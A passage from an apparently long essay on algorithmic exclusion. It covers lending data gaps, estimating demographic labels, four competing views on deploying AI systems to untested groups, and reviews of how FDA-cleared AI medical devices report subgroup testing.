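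A simulation in the same paper shows how a model's own decisions can make the problem worse. A lender approved the applicants its model rated safest, retrained the model on them and repeated this 500 times. A test on approved applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model chose would go bad. When the model chose from new applicants, about 21% did. Earlier versions of the model had already filtered the people in the test, so they didn't represent the applicants the model would assess in use.

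D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a microlending company whose loan officers made the decisions. He could check the repayment record when the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there was no record when the AI would have granted a loan that an officer had refused.

Suppose the AI would approve 400 people. Loan officers approved 300 of them, of whom 30 defaulted, and turned down the other 100. If all 100 would have repaid, the AI's default rate would be 30 out of 400, or 7.5%. If none would have, it would be 130 out of 400, or 32.5%. Without further assumptions, the data can't narrow that range. The range widens as the share of the AI's approvals that officers turned down grows, so a system that lends to people the old process excluded is the hardest to evaluate.

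The same gap undermines comparisons between groups. If loan officers rejected nearly everyone from a group, the bank has those applicants' incomes and occupations on file but almost no repayment records, and a fairness check on approved applicants won't detect disparities among the rejected ones. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) recommends that evaluators at least measure fairness on the population the system will be used on. For a lender, that means granting some loans it expects not to be repaid, as Monedo did, but a court can hardly release defendants at random to collect the equivalent data.

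### Why developers don't know who belongs to a group

Even a company that has the true answers can't calculate accuracy for each group without knowing who belongs to which. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) explain in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* why a company often lacks this information. The EU's data-protection law allows companies to collect data on race, religion or sexuality only under strict conditions, and company lawyers tend to advise against collecting it unless the law requires it. A company that discovers discrimination in its own product and has no plan to fix it also exposes itself to lawsuits, which gives it a reason not to look. Andrus and Villeneuve think cost and organisational risk are the most likely barriers.

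*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes US lending rules as they stood in 2022. Regulation B, which implements a 1974 anti-discrimination law, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because a 1975 law requires many lenders to collect and report race and gender. Other lenders may ask in order to test themselves for discrimination, provided that answering is voluntary, but they rarely do. One suggested reason is that they fear the data would support claims against them. The Federal Reserve considered lifting the ban in 2003 but kept it, arguing that lenders might use the information to discriminate and that data collected voluntarily would be too inconsistent to compare. The first concern is serious, but the ban also makes it harder to find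 out whether lenders who lack this information discriminate anyway.

Many people also don't want to disclose which groups they belong to. Andrus and Villeneuve note that asking people directly probably gives the most accurate labels but also the most missing data. They cite the dating app Grindr, where far fewer users shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. People with the most to lose from disclosure have the strongest reason not to answer, and they often belong to the groups for which accuracy is unmeasured.

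Caution about collecting demographic data is justified. A government can use country of birth and language to infer who lacks immigration papers. Data can also be reused for a new purpose. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, then in March 2020 used it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Collecting more data can also increase surveillance of groups that institutions already watch closely. A form with only two genders misrepresents anyone who fits neither, and a company that designs both the categories and the fairness test decides what counts as unfair treatment.

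Andrus and Villeneuve don't rule out collecting such data, but they want the groups concerned to have a say in how it is gathered and used. They also point out that small studies and qualitative research can reveal disparities. Their white paper for the Partnership on AI describes how many US state and local agencies left race out of their early COVID-19 records, which largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities were until the data improved.

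Much of this danger comes from labelling every user, which measuring accuracy doesn't require. Withings could learn how its scale performs for transgender people by inviting volunteers to a single study, scanning them with a reference method and deleting their names. It would still have to persuade people to take part, but that is a much smaller request than a compulsory question in the app.

### Guessing the labels

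When nobody recorded group membership, analysts often estimate it. In the United States, the usual tool for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood with census figures on the race of people who share their surname, and gives a probability for each of six categories: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian American or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used BISG to build discrimination cases against lenders.

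An analyst can then calculate a group's error rate by counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, worked out how far this goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and an algorithm misses some of them:

| | Members of G | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 800 |
| Patients the algorithm misses | 80 (40%) | 80 (10%) |
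| Average estimated probability of belonging to G | 0.70 | 0.075 |

The probabilities look good, since they add up to 200 people, exactly the size of G. The estimated miss rate for G is the sum of the probabilities of the missed patients divided by the sum for all patients:

(80 × 0.70 + 80 × 0.075) / (200 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.075) = 62 / 200 = 31%

The same calculation for everyone else gives about 12%. The estimated gap is 19 points instead of the true 30 because each group's figure includes some of the other group's patients. If the probabilities were highest for the members of G whom the algorithm misses most often, the estimate could be too high instead.

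The general formula for the error in G's miss rate is:

error = [(1 − m_G) × m × ε − m_G × (1 − m) × ε′] / p

Here m_G is the estimated miss rate for G, m is the overall miss rate, and p is G's share of the patients with the disease. The error in each patient's estimated probability of belonging to G is that probability minus 1 if the patient belongs to G, or minus 0 if not. ε is the average of this error among the patients the algorithm missed, and ε′ is the average among those it caught. In the example, m_G is 0.31, m is 0.16, p is 0.2, ε is −0.1125 and ε′ is about 0.021. The error in the estimated miss rate is −0.09, which is the estimated 31% minus the actual 40%.

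Calculating ε and ε′ requires knowing who actually belongs to G. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the range of miss rates they produce. This shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, but the width of the range depends on what the analyst considers plausible.

Estimated labels also can't identify groups that the source data doesn't distinguish. BISG places Hmong and Japanese Americans in the same category, and it doesn't estimate gender identity. Newer methods have the same limit. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which concerns AI models that describe medical images, used existing software to predict patients' sex and age from chest X-rays. Given X-rays from a random man and a random woman, the software correctly identified which was which about 95% of the time on one dataset and 98% on another. Its age estimates were off by six to seven years on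 average. It could do this because it had learned from images labeled with sex and age. Estimating labels also adds no new people to the data, so it helps only when members of a group are already there but unidentified.

Some researchers have recently tried to measure disparities without assigning a group label to any individual. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while the census has figures on occupation and ethnicity. They generate the combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources and calculate the gap in approval rates under each one. The gap can vary widely between combinations. If half of all nurses have savings and half belong to a particular ethnic group, every nurse in that group could have savings, or none could.

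In 25,000 simulated audits, the range always contained the true disparity in approval rates. Averaging over the range gave estimates that were almost exactly right on average, but individual estimates varied around the truth with a spread of about 15 percentage points. Ramineni and colleagues consider this reasonably accurate in most cases, but it would be too coarse for an auditor who suspected a gap of ten points. The method covers only approval rates, which an auditor can calculate without knowing who repaid. Measuring accuracy for each group would also require repayment records.

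Tomar tested whether missing group labels also affect which method an auditor recommends for making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it more often, in 54%, partly because each rerun also drew a different sample of people. These results don't show that accuracy figures are reliable without labels, because Tomar kept the complete labels for the final evaluation. An auditor who lacked them could not have calculated the group results.

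Research on incomplete data can itself leave out groups. One of the real datasets Ramineni and colleagues used was COMPAS, a set of American criminal-justice records for predicting reoffending. Their version has 5,278 people, all recorded as Black or white, although the original records also include Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants.

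## Four views of what should follow when a group is untested

Suppose a hospital wants to use software that checks photographs of skin for cancer, but the developer tested it only on people with light skin. Nobody knows how accurate it is on dark skin, and ordinary use is unlikely to reveal this. The hospital must decide what to do when a patient with dark skin arrives. It could refuse to use the software until the developer has included people with dark skin in its data and tested the software on them. It could use the software only on patients with light skin and tell other patients why. It could use it on every patient unless somebody gives a reason to expect it to fail. Or it could ask whether people with dark skin would benefit from having their photographs in the data.

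Each of these answers has serious defenders, though few of them would give the same answer for every system. Much of the disagreement comes from the examples they start with, because people who want more inclusion usually write about medical tools and people who distrust it often write about police cameras.

### Include and test everyone affected

Ibrahim and colleagues set out the medical version of this view in *Health data poverty* (2021). Their term describes people who are unable "to benefit from a discovery or innovation due to a scarcity of data" that represents them adequately. They warn that a group may miss out on the benefits of a new tool, or may get one that harms its members. Denniston, an eye specialist and one of Ibrahim's co-authors, compares such a tool in *Leaving none behind in the digital health era* (2020) to a satnav that works brilliantly in London or New York but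 may get you lost anywhere else.

Gaps in health data tend to follow existing disadvantage. According to *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, most health datasets come from a few countries, and minority groups are often underrepresented even in those countries. Poorer health systems may also lack the money to organise the records they have. A tool built on this data will probably work best for people who already get the best care, so doing nothing could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

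That paper contains the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international programme on health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. In the first of three survey rounds, 194 people voted on the draft items. At a two-day meeting, 26 people then settled the final 29 items, each of which needed at least 70% of the votes. The programme wants health technologies that are "not just safe on average, but safe for all".

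Under this approach, a developer first lists the groups that might be at risk, using published research and advice from clinicians and people with relevant experience. The developer includes those groups in the data where possible and reports the system's accuracy for each one, with a margin of uncertainty. The developer then checks other groups in the data for gaps that nobody predicted, and plans how to monitor and reduce the risks found.

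An obvious objection is that there are too many groups. The STANDING Together authors name 18 characteristics that a developer might consider, from sex and age to caste, occupation and language. If each had only two values, they would divide people into 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. The number of people needed to measure an accuracy of about 90% to within three points either way, with 95% confidence, is:

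n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Testing every combination would therefore take about 100 million people. Even for one group that makes up 0.5% of the population, a developer who recruits at random would need about 77,000 participants to find 384 members.

STANDING Together describes the listing of groups as "not intended to be an exhaustive search for all possible groups", and a developer can recruit members of a small group directly. This answers the objection about cost, but a list based on known or suspected risks will leave out groups that nobody suspects are at risk, and the later check for unexpected gaps covers only people who are already in the data. The programme had a similar problem, because it worked mostly online and in English, which STANDING Together acknowledges will have excluded some potential participants.

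Another objection is that leaving people out of the data is only one cause of unfair results. Stinson (2022) raises it in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on bias, in response to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. After a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man, LeCun blamed the training photographs, most of which showed white people. He wrote that the same system trained on data from Senegal would make everyone look African.

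Stinson grants that making a dataset more inclusive sometimes solves the problem, but argues that it doesn't always. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list already included every child, so adding names would not have prevented the delay.

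The example suggests that adding data will not work in every case, but it is a much weaker argument against testing, because the school boards could have found the problem by comparing waiting times between groups. STANDING Together cites an American algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs to predict how much care they needed. The algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though they were in the data, because hospitals and insurers had historically spent too little on them. Researchers found the error by comparing patients with the same score, and it could then be corrected by changing what the algorithm predicted.

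Inclusion also takes time. The STANDING Together recommendations acknowledge that small teams may lack the resources to follow all of them, and they ask funders to help. Until the data exists, they ask developers to state which groups are missing and why. This is close to a more modest view, that the main obligation is to state the limits honestly.

### Name the people tested, and go no further

Drug labels have long stated what a drug is for and which patients it is for, and makers of medical devices usually have to specify an intended use and the population it covers. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) brought the idea to machine learning in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposing that developers publish a short document with each trained model, stating its intended use and its accuracy for different groups and conditions.

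Labelling takes little work, and a developer can do it immediately without collecting data on anyone. It also stops readers from mistaking a missing result for a good one. STANDING Together asks developers to explain when they can't calculate accuracy for a group because the data contains none of its members. The programme would count a clear account of a dataset's limits as a strength of the dataset, and the lack of one as a weakness. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later summary of the recommendations, puts transparent reporting first among their aims.

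A label for a scale that used the Geneva equation could be short. It would describe the 343 healthy white adults in the sample, give the typical error for them, and add that the researchers tested the equation on nobody else.

In the stricter version of this view, the system also abstains, meaning it gives no result for anyone outside the tested population. The scale has its user's height and weight, so it could withhold the body-fat figure from anyone whose body mass index falls outside the sample's range of 17.0 to 33.8. At a height of 170 cm, that means anyone below about 49 kg or above about 98 kg. But an electric current doesn't reveal whether the user is white or takes testosterone. The scale would have to ask, which raises the problems of collecting sensitive information, and it would deny a result to people from untested groups who answered honestly.

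Denniston makes the main objection to using software only on the groups it was tested on. He doesn't want eligibility for a new skin-cancer screening service to depend on ethnicity. A hospital that used its software only on light skin would be offering such a service, even if its reasons were honest. Other patients would get no prediction instead of one of unknown accuracy, and Tucker ranks a missing prediction as a harm equal to bias.

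A label can also become a substitute for testing. In the 1960s, American drug companies often printed warnings that nobody had established how to use a medicine in children. Doctors still had to treat sick children, so they prescribed many of these drugs anyway and guessed the dose. The paediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans" in 1968. The warnings were accurate, but they moved the risk from the manufacturer to the doctor and the child, and companies had little reason to run the missing trials.

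Defenders of labelling can reply that a label doesn't have to forbid anything. A doctor who knows that the skin-cancer software is untested on dark skin can still use it, disregard a reassuring result and refer the patient if in doubt. Publishing the gap also gives patients and regulators something specific to complain about. A label that forbids nothing is compatible with all the other views, since nobody argues that developers should hide whom they tested. Albert and Delano accept that companies may find it hard to be fully honest about their products' accuracy, but suggest that a company reconsider its business model if honesty would make customers hesitate.

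The strict form, turning off the software for untested groups, is harder to defend, and how much harm it does depends on what the patient gets instead. It does little harm if a dermatologist can see the patient tomorrow, but if the wait is six months, a tool of unknown accuracy may be better than nothing.

### Use it unless there is a reason to expect failure

People who take this view start from that comparison. Suppose doctors working alone catch 70 of every 100 skin cancers in patients with dark skin. Suppose also that doctors using the software would catch 90 if it worked as well on these patients as on everyone else, and 50 if it worked badly and misled them. If p is the probability that it works well, the expected number of cancers caught is:

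90p + 50(1 − p)

On average, the software would catch more than the 70 cancers caught without it whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.8, it would catch 82 on average, so withholding it would mean missing 12 more. The calculation leaves out false alarms, but it shows that withholding the software can also harm patients in the group the cautious policy is meant to protect.

Two other arguments support this view. The first is that people share most of their physiology, so most differences between groups don't matter for most predictions. The second is that if there are hundreds of thousands of possible groups, every tool is untested on most of them. A rule against using tools on untested groups, applied consistently, would then rule out nearly all of medicine.

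Drug regulators have a detailed version of this position. In 1998, the International Conference on Harmonisation, a joint body of regulators and drug companies, published a guideline called E5 on when one country should accept trials from another. Under E5, regulators consider whether a drug has properties that make ethnic differences likely to matter, rather than requiring companies to repeat every trial in each new population. A drug is less likely to be a problem if it is safe and effective over a wide range of doses and the body breaks it down in several ways. If there is a specific reason to think the populations differ, the regulator can ask for a "bridging study", a smaller trial in the new population, with only as much testing as that reason justifies.

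The same test would count against the skin-cancer software, because it relies on colour and contrast in a photograph and skin colour is an obvious reason to expect trouble. A consistent defender of this view would want a study in patients with dark skin before using the software on them. They would be more willing to accept software that looks for broken wrists in X-rays, where skin colour doesn't appear in the image.

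General-purpose AI models may strengthen the case. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) contrasts them with narrow models, which learn one task from medical examples and can fail to learn patterns missing from those examples. Keeling's example is a model that predicts stroke from a measure of blood sugar. Blood sugar is more strongly linked to stroke in women over 55 than in younger women, so a model trained on too few older women would apply the younger women's pattern to them and predict poorly.

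A generalist model is first trained on a large amount of ordinary material. The language model BERT, for example, was first trained to predict hidden words in English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Developers then adapted it to medicine by training it on research abstracts or clinical notes. What the model learned earlier may still cover a group that is missing from the clinical notes, so the group's absence from the notes is weaker evidence that the model will do badly. Keeling, a researcher at Google, argues that such models complicate the usual explanation that gaps in performance mirror gaps in the training data.

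Keeling argues that generalist models also introduce new kinds of bias, and his paper recommends ways to reduce it. He doesn't conclude that developers can skip testing. These models are also harder to label, because nobody can list the people behind Wikipedia the way a researcher can list the 343 people behind the Geneva equation. It is more useful for a generalist model's label to say whom the developers tested it on than whom it learned from.

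If a system is presumed to work for an untested group until there is reason to expect failure, that reason will rarely emerge, because errors such as missed cancers usually go unrecorded. Most of the evidence against the presumption would come from tests that the presumption makes unnecessary.

Intuition is a poor substitute for those tests. X-rays don't show skin colour, but according to STANDING Together, algorithms have learned to infer attributes such as race without being trained to. It also cites chest X-ray systems that missed disease more often in underserved groups. A doctor who assumed that race couldn't matter in an X-ray would have been wrong about those systems.

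People may not change what they do even when they have good reason to. Albert and Delano cite studies from 2005 and 2007 which found that pulse oximeters were less accurate on darker skin. Hospitals kept using them, and the study of missed low oxygen in Black patients appeared only in 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic renewed interest in the problem. This suggests that using a device until someone finds a problem can turn into using it even after the problem is found, though it doesn't show that hospitals should have discarded the oximeters, since a flawed one may be better than none.

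Defenders of the permissive view can answer that use should come with conditions. A hospital could use the software on everyone, record the results for each group, and stop by a set date if the results are poor or nobody has collected them. This is a reasonable compromise for a tool whose mistakes become known. For skin cancer, the hospital would also have to follow up some patients the software had cleared to find missed cancers, much as the lender Monedo approved some applicants at random.

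Another worry is that, in the calculation above, patients with light skin get a tool with known accuracy while patients with dark skin take a gamble, though one that is favourable on average. Many people would accept that gamble, but they can do so only if somebody tells them about it, so the permissive view also requires the label.

### Ask first whether the group gains

The views described so far assume that a group benefits from a system that works well on its members. Albert and Delano (2022) question this assumption. They reject the idea that AI ethics should aim to include everyone in algorithmic systems, and argue that whether inclusion is the right aim depends on who benefits from the technology. They divide exclusion into direct and indirect forms, which probably correspond to absence from the data and to records that hide a group's needs. They also connect exclusion to what they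 call "category-based erasure". A form that offers only "male" and "female" would be an example, because it can't record that someone is nonbinary.

The chapter also draws on the idea of predatory inclusion, which the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor developed in *Race for Profit* (2019), a study of American housing. Banks and the government had denied mortgages to Black families for decades. New programmes then gave these families access to loans, but on worse terms and often for houses in poor condition, and many ended up worse off. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, uses the term for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good.

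Its example is a project that scanned the faces of Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in return for five-dollar gift cards. News reports in 2019 linked the project to Google, which wanted its face recognition to work better on dark skin. The project was progress by the standard of inclusion. MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition* reprints the reaction of the activist Malkia Cyril, who accepted that face recognition misidentifies Black and brown people more often, but argued that "the goal should not be to improve the accuracy" of such an invasive system.

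Hassein (2017) had already made the argument at more length in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. Hassein, a Black software developer who wants to abolish police and prisons, sympathised with researchers who had shown that the software often failed to detect Black faces. He supported their goals "abstractly", but asked who would gain from a system that could reliably identify Black people. Half of American adults were already in a police face-recognition database, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death in 2015. Hassein expected the people who controlled these systems to be mostly oppressors of Black people, so he saw no reason to help the systems recognise Black faces. He thought that being hard to recognise might even offer some temporary protection.

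A made-up example shows where he parts from the people who want to fix the software. Police scan a crowd of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are on a watch list. The developer then adds more Black faces to the training data:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list whom the system identifies | 50 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| People not on the list whom it wrongly flags | 99 of 9,900 | 10 of 9,900 |

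Someone who wants accurate software will point to the 89 people who no longer face a wrongful stop. Hassein would point to the 45 extra people the police can now identify, some of whom may be on the list only because they attended a protest. The two sides can agree on the numbers in the table but disagree about whether the change is an improvement, because they disagree about whether the list is legitimate.

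In *The Body Instrumental*, Keyes (2019) objects to software that infers gender from a face. In 2019 a scheme in Berlin used it to give women a discount on public transport for Equal Pay Day. Keyes argues that nobody can tell a person's gender from their appearance, so more data could not make the software accurate. In Keyes's view, adding transgender people to the training set, or a third category to the output, would only make the product look more acceptable. Keyes wants legislators to ban the software.

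Keyes also argues that measuring people changes how others treat them, and gives the example of a scale that the endocrinologist Harry Benjamin published in 1966, which sorted transgender patients into six types. Doctors offered hormones and surgery mainly to those who fitted Benjamin's picture of a "true" transsexual, which included being heterosexual after transition. People who needed treatment had a reason to describe themselves in those terms, and some who didn't fit came to doubt that they were transgender. Keyes fears that gender-recognition software could do the same to far more people, for instance by controlling access to bathrooms.

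*Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) argues that inclusion attracts companies because it turns every criticism into a request for improvement. When critics show that a system harms a group, the company can admit the fault and promise a more inclusive version, and people stop asking whether anyone should build the system. Hoffmann observes that the word "no" is almost absent from discussions of data ethics. The company also gets good publicity, more data to sell or use, and some protection from regulators. It sets the terms on which it recognizes the group, and members who reject those terms go without recognition.

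Hoffmann's examples include Facebook, which in 2014 expanded its gender options from two to 56, and Tinder, which added options after reports that other users were harassing transgender people. She grants that such settings can reduce harm to individuals. But she thinks Tinder's change left transgender users responsible for their own safety, when the company should have been accountable to them.

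The most serious objection to staying out of the data is that police can still scan people's faces with software that wasn't trained on people who look like them. If the software is inaccurate for Black people, police may arrest the wrong person, as Detroit officers did with Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match. The protection from being recognised that Hassein describes exists only if the software fails by finding no match. The group is still surveilled, and is also harmed by the errors, if the software finds the wrong match.

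Hassein replies that people should demand a ban on police use, not better software. Such a ban could happen. Hoffmann notes that while she was revising her article, IBM announced that it would stop working on face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would no longer sell it to the police. But a ban protects people only if it passes, and in the meantime each wrongful match harms someone. How much to prepare for the possibility that it won't pass is partly a political judgement, and Hassein and the reformers he criticises disagree about how likely a ban is.

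Hassein's argument also depends on measurement. He calls for a ban on "such unreliable surveillance technologies", and he knows they are unreliable because researchers tested them on Black faces. Testing a system on a group doesn't require training it to work better on that group. An independent researcher can test it with a small number of volunteers and publish the error rates without giving the company any photographs. People who oppose improving a system may therefore still have good reason to want its accuracy measured, though the company can use the published error rates to improve it.

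It is also unclear who should decide for a group. Hassein writes as one Black programmer. The Algorithmic Justice League holds that "technology should serve all of us", and its founder, Joy Buolamwini, had to wear a white mask before face-detection software would detect her face. Neither Hassein nor the League can speak for all Black people. Asking a group doesn't settle the question if some members want a tool to work for them and others want nobody to build it.

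Hoffmann's analysis is least helpful for tools that clearly benefit the people they measure. A correct oximeter reading helps the patient, and it would be perverse to oppose more accurate readings for Black patients because the manufacturer might get good publicity. Her article gives no test for separating cases like this from face recognition. A rough test, based on these examples, is whether a correct result helps the person or helps someone else act against them. This separates oximeters and skin-cancer software from police cameras.

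Many systems fall in between. The model that looks for patients who might benefit from HIV-prevention drugs could get a transgender woman useful treatment, or it could put a damaging guess about her in a record others can read. Lenders can use a credit score to offer someone a fair loan or an expensive one. Whether these systems serve a group's interest depends on the rules for their use, which accuracy figures don't measure.

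Albert and Delano's work on scales belongs in this middle ground. They suggest that body-fat scales may be inseparable from a culture hostile to fat people, but they also hold that transgender and nonbinary people deserve access to tools for learning about themselves. They would prefer to involve transgender people from the start, when designers decide what problem a device should solve, instead of adding them to the data afterwards. Members of the group could then say that they don't want the device. This approach is slower than adding data or printing a label, and Albert and Delano don't expect companies to adopt it soon.

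The STANDING Together recommendations acknowledge part of the worry. They warn that detailed records of groups facing discrimination or prosecution could put their members at greater risk, and they ask dataset curators to weigh this. In medicine, advocates of inclusion and their critics therefore disagree less than the slogans suggest.

### Five questions that divide them

Someone choosing among these views for a real system would need to answer five questions, the first four mostly factual and the last mostly moral.

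1. How often do developers leave groups out, and do they tell anyone? If omissions were rare and clearly stated, labels would do most of the work and there would be less need for new rules. If most systems leave out many groups without saying so, users can't weigh the risk or agree to it.

2. Can anyone estimate a system's accuracy for a group without data on it? The case for testing every affected group is much weaker if indirect methods work. If they don't, a presumption that a system works is little more than a guess.

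3. Do systems actually do worse for groups they never contained? The permissive view needs the answer to be "usually not by much", or at least needs the exceptions to be predictable. Large and surprising failures would favour strict limits on use.

4. Does adding the missing people fix the problem? Advocates of inclusion expect it to help, while Stinson thinks it sometimes won't and Keyes thinks that for some systems it can't. The answer also affects how much a group can expect in return for giving up its data.

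5. Who should have to show that a system works, and for whom? While the accuracy is unknown, somebody bears the risk. It could fall on the developer, who would have to test before selling, or on the missing group, whose members would have to show that they had been harmed. The same question covers whether a group may refuse a system that works perfectly well.

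## How often groups are left out, and whether anyone is told

Reviewers who want to know how often developers leave groups out mostly have to rely on what developers publish about their tests. Sometimes this information shows whether a developer tested members of a group, but often it is too limited to tell.

A published report may leave out a group because nobody tested it or because nobody released the results, and the two cases call for different remedies. Suppose the maker of a heart monitor tested it on women over 80 and kept the results private. The maker knows how accurate it is for them and could close the gap by publishing a table. If nobody tested it on women over 80, somebody has to recruit them and run the test. Only the second case is algorithmic exclusion in the strict sense. A doctor can't tell the two apart from the published documents and should treat the accuracy as unknown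 in both. A regulator choosing between requiring makers to publish results and requiring them to run tests needs to know how common each case is.

### AI devices for children

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, and publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the documents for 876 devices authorised by March 2024. Of these, 149 had labels that covered patients under 18. The makers of 28 had tested the finished algorithm on data that included children, and the makers of 22 had tested it only on adults. For the other 99, the documents contained too little information to tell whether children were included.

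The number of devices that nobody tested on children therefore depends on what the makers of those 99 did:

| Assumption about the 99 | Devices not tested on children | Share of the 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers tested all of them on children | 22 | 15% |
| Makers tested the same share as among the 50 known cases | 66 | 44% |
| Makers tested none of them on children | 121 | 81% |

A company that had tested its device on children and wanted to sell it for them had good reason to say so, which favours the higher figures. But the FDA doesn't require companies to state whether they tested on children, and 95 of the 99 summaries gave no ages for any patients. Those 95 probably don't mention children because the summaries are so brief, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Still, a doctor who looks up one of these devices will find no evidence of a test on children about four times in five.

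The 22 devices are the strongest evidence of exclusion here, because the FDA authorised labels that cover children although the makers had described testing them only on adults. The 28 devices tested on children are weaker evidence of inclusion. Brewster and colleagues counted a device if its test data included patients under 18, so a few teenagers among hundreds of adults would have been enough. The maker didn't have to report accuracy for them separately.

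Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found only 42 devices for patients under 18 in a longer list of 952. Most of the difference from Brewster's 149 probably comes from definitions, because Zapotoczny and colleagues separately counted another 102 devices with general labels, such as "all ages", which would bring their total to 144. They found no registered trial for any of those 102, so they couldn't check whether children had taken part. Only five devices on the list were exclusively for children, and the first of them reached the market in 2020.

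They also read the makers' statements of intended use. Of the 948 devices that had one, 565 (60%) had a statement that gave no patient ages. The view that developers need only name the people they tested depends on documents like these, most of which omit even the intended age group.

### Age, sex and race in American device summaries

Makers report race less often than age. Brewster and colleagues found information on patients' ages for 28% of devices. A review of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 found that only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested (cited in Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*).

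Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, studied almost the same list and reported that 95.5% of summaries gave no demographic information. That figure seems to refer only to race and ethnicity, because the only breakdown they give for the remaining 31 devices is the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, and a figure that included age would be hard to reconcile with Brewster's 28%. In 18 of those 31 studies, minorities made up at least a fifth of the participants. This is mildly encouraging, but companies with diverse samples have more reason to describe them, so these studies are weak evidence about the other 660 devices.

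Reporting has improved. Almarie and colleagues examined the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that 26 device summaries (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity and 73 (43.5%) reported sex. The share reporting race or ethnicity was about four times that in the earlier review, but about five in six summaries still omitted it.

A summary can list how many Black patients took part without giving the device's accuracy for them. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted devices whose makers reported separate results for at least one group. They found 60 (8.7%), including 49 with results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. The share rose from 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 to 19.3% of those authorised since.

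Some makers published no test on any patients. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) looked for clinical performance studies of 903 devices and found them for 505 (56%). For 218 (24%), the maker said it had done none, and for 180 (20%) it didn't specify. The share with no clinical study is between 24% and 44%. This range is much narrower than the one for children because more makers gave a clear answer.

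None of the 218 devices has a measured clinical accuracy for any group, so singling out one group as missing would be misleading. Almost all devices on the list reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require clinical testing. The lack of a study is probably less worrying for some devices than for others. In the list that Zapotoczny and colleagues studied, 395 of the 952 entries fell into three technical categories covering image-processing software, X-ray tomography and ultrasound. Some of these products may produce or tidy up an image for a doctor to read without making a diagnosis.

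Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 145 of the 505 devices with a clinical study, and on age subgroups for 117. Those are 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

These reviews stop at the end of 2024. The list grew from 952 entries in November 2024 to 1,357 by 5 December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The same paper notes that manufacturers may run validation studies internally without disclosing them, so some of the gaps in the FDA's summaries may reflect unreported studies rather than missing ones.

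### Published studies, and devices outside the United States

Some of the missing information may be in scientific journals. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research connected to 272 of the 691 devices they studied. Treating a short summary as a full record of testing could therefore lead readers to overestimate how many groups were never tested.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched the literature and found 545 external validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Excluding studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, where comparing the sexes makes no sense, 81% of studies gave the number of men and women. Only 14% gave the number of patients in two or more age groups, and 8% did so for race or ethnicity.

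Only 77 of these 545 studies gave both the number of patients in a group and the product's accuracy for that group, and only eight did this for race or ethnicity. Studies funded by the product's maker were as likely as others to include group results.

Newer studies weren't significantly more likely to include them either, although the FDA's summaries did improve. One possible explanation is that the FDA's recommendations for more transparency, which began in 2021, influenced what companies sent to the agency more than what researchers sent to journals.

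When a study gives a group's size but not its results, readers can still work out how bad the results could be. In the worst case for a group, every patient the product missed belongs to it. Walston and colleagues write the group's lowest possible sensitivity, or share of cases caught, as:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

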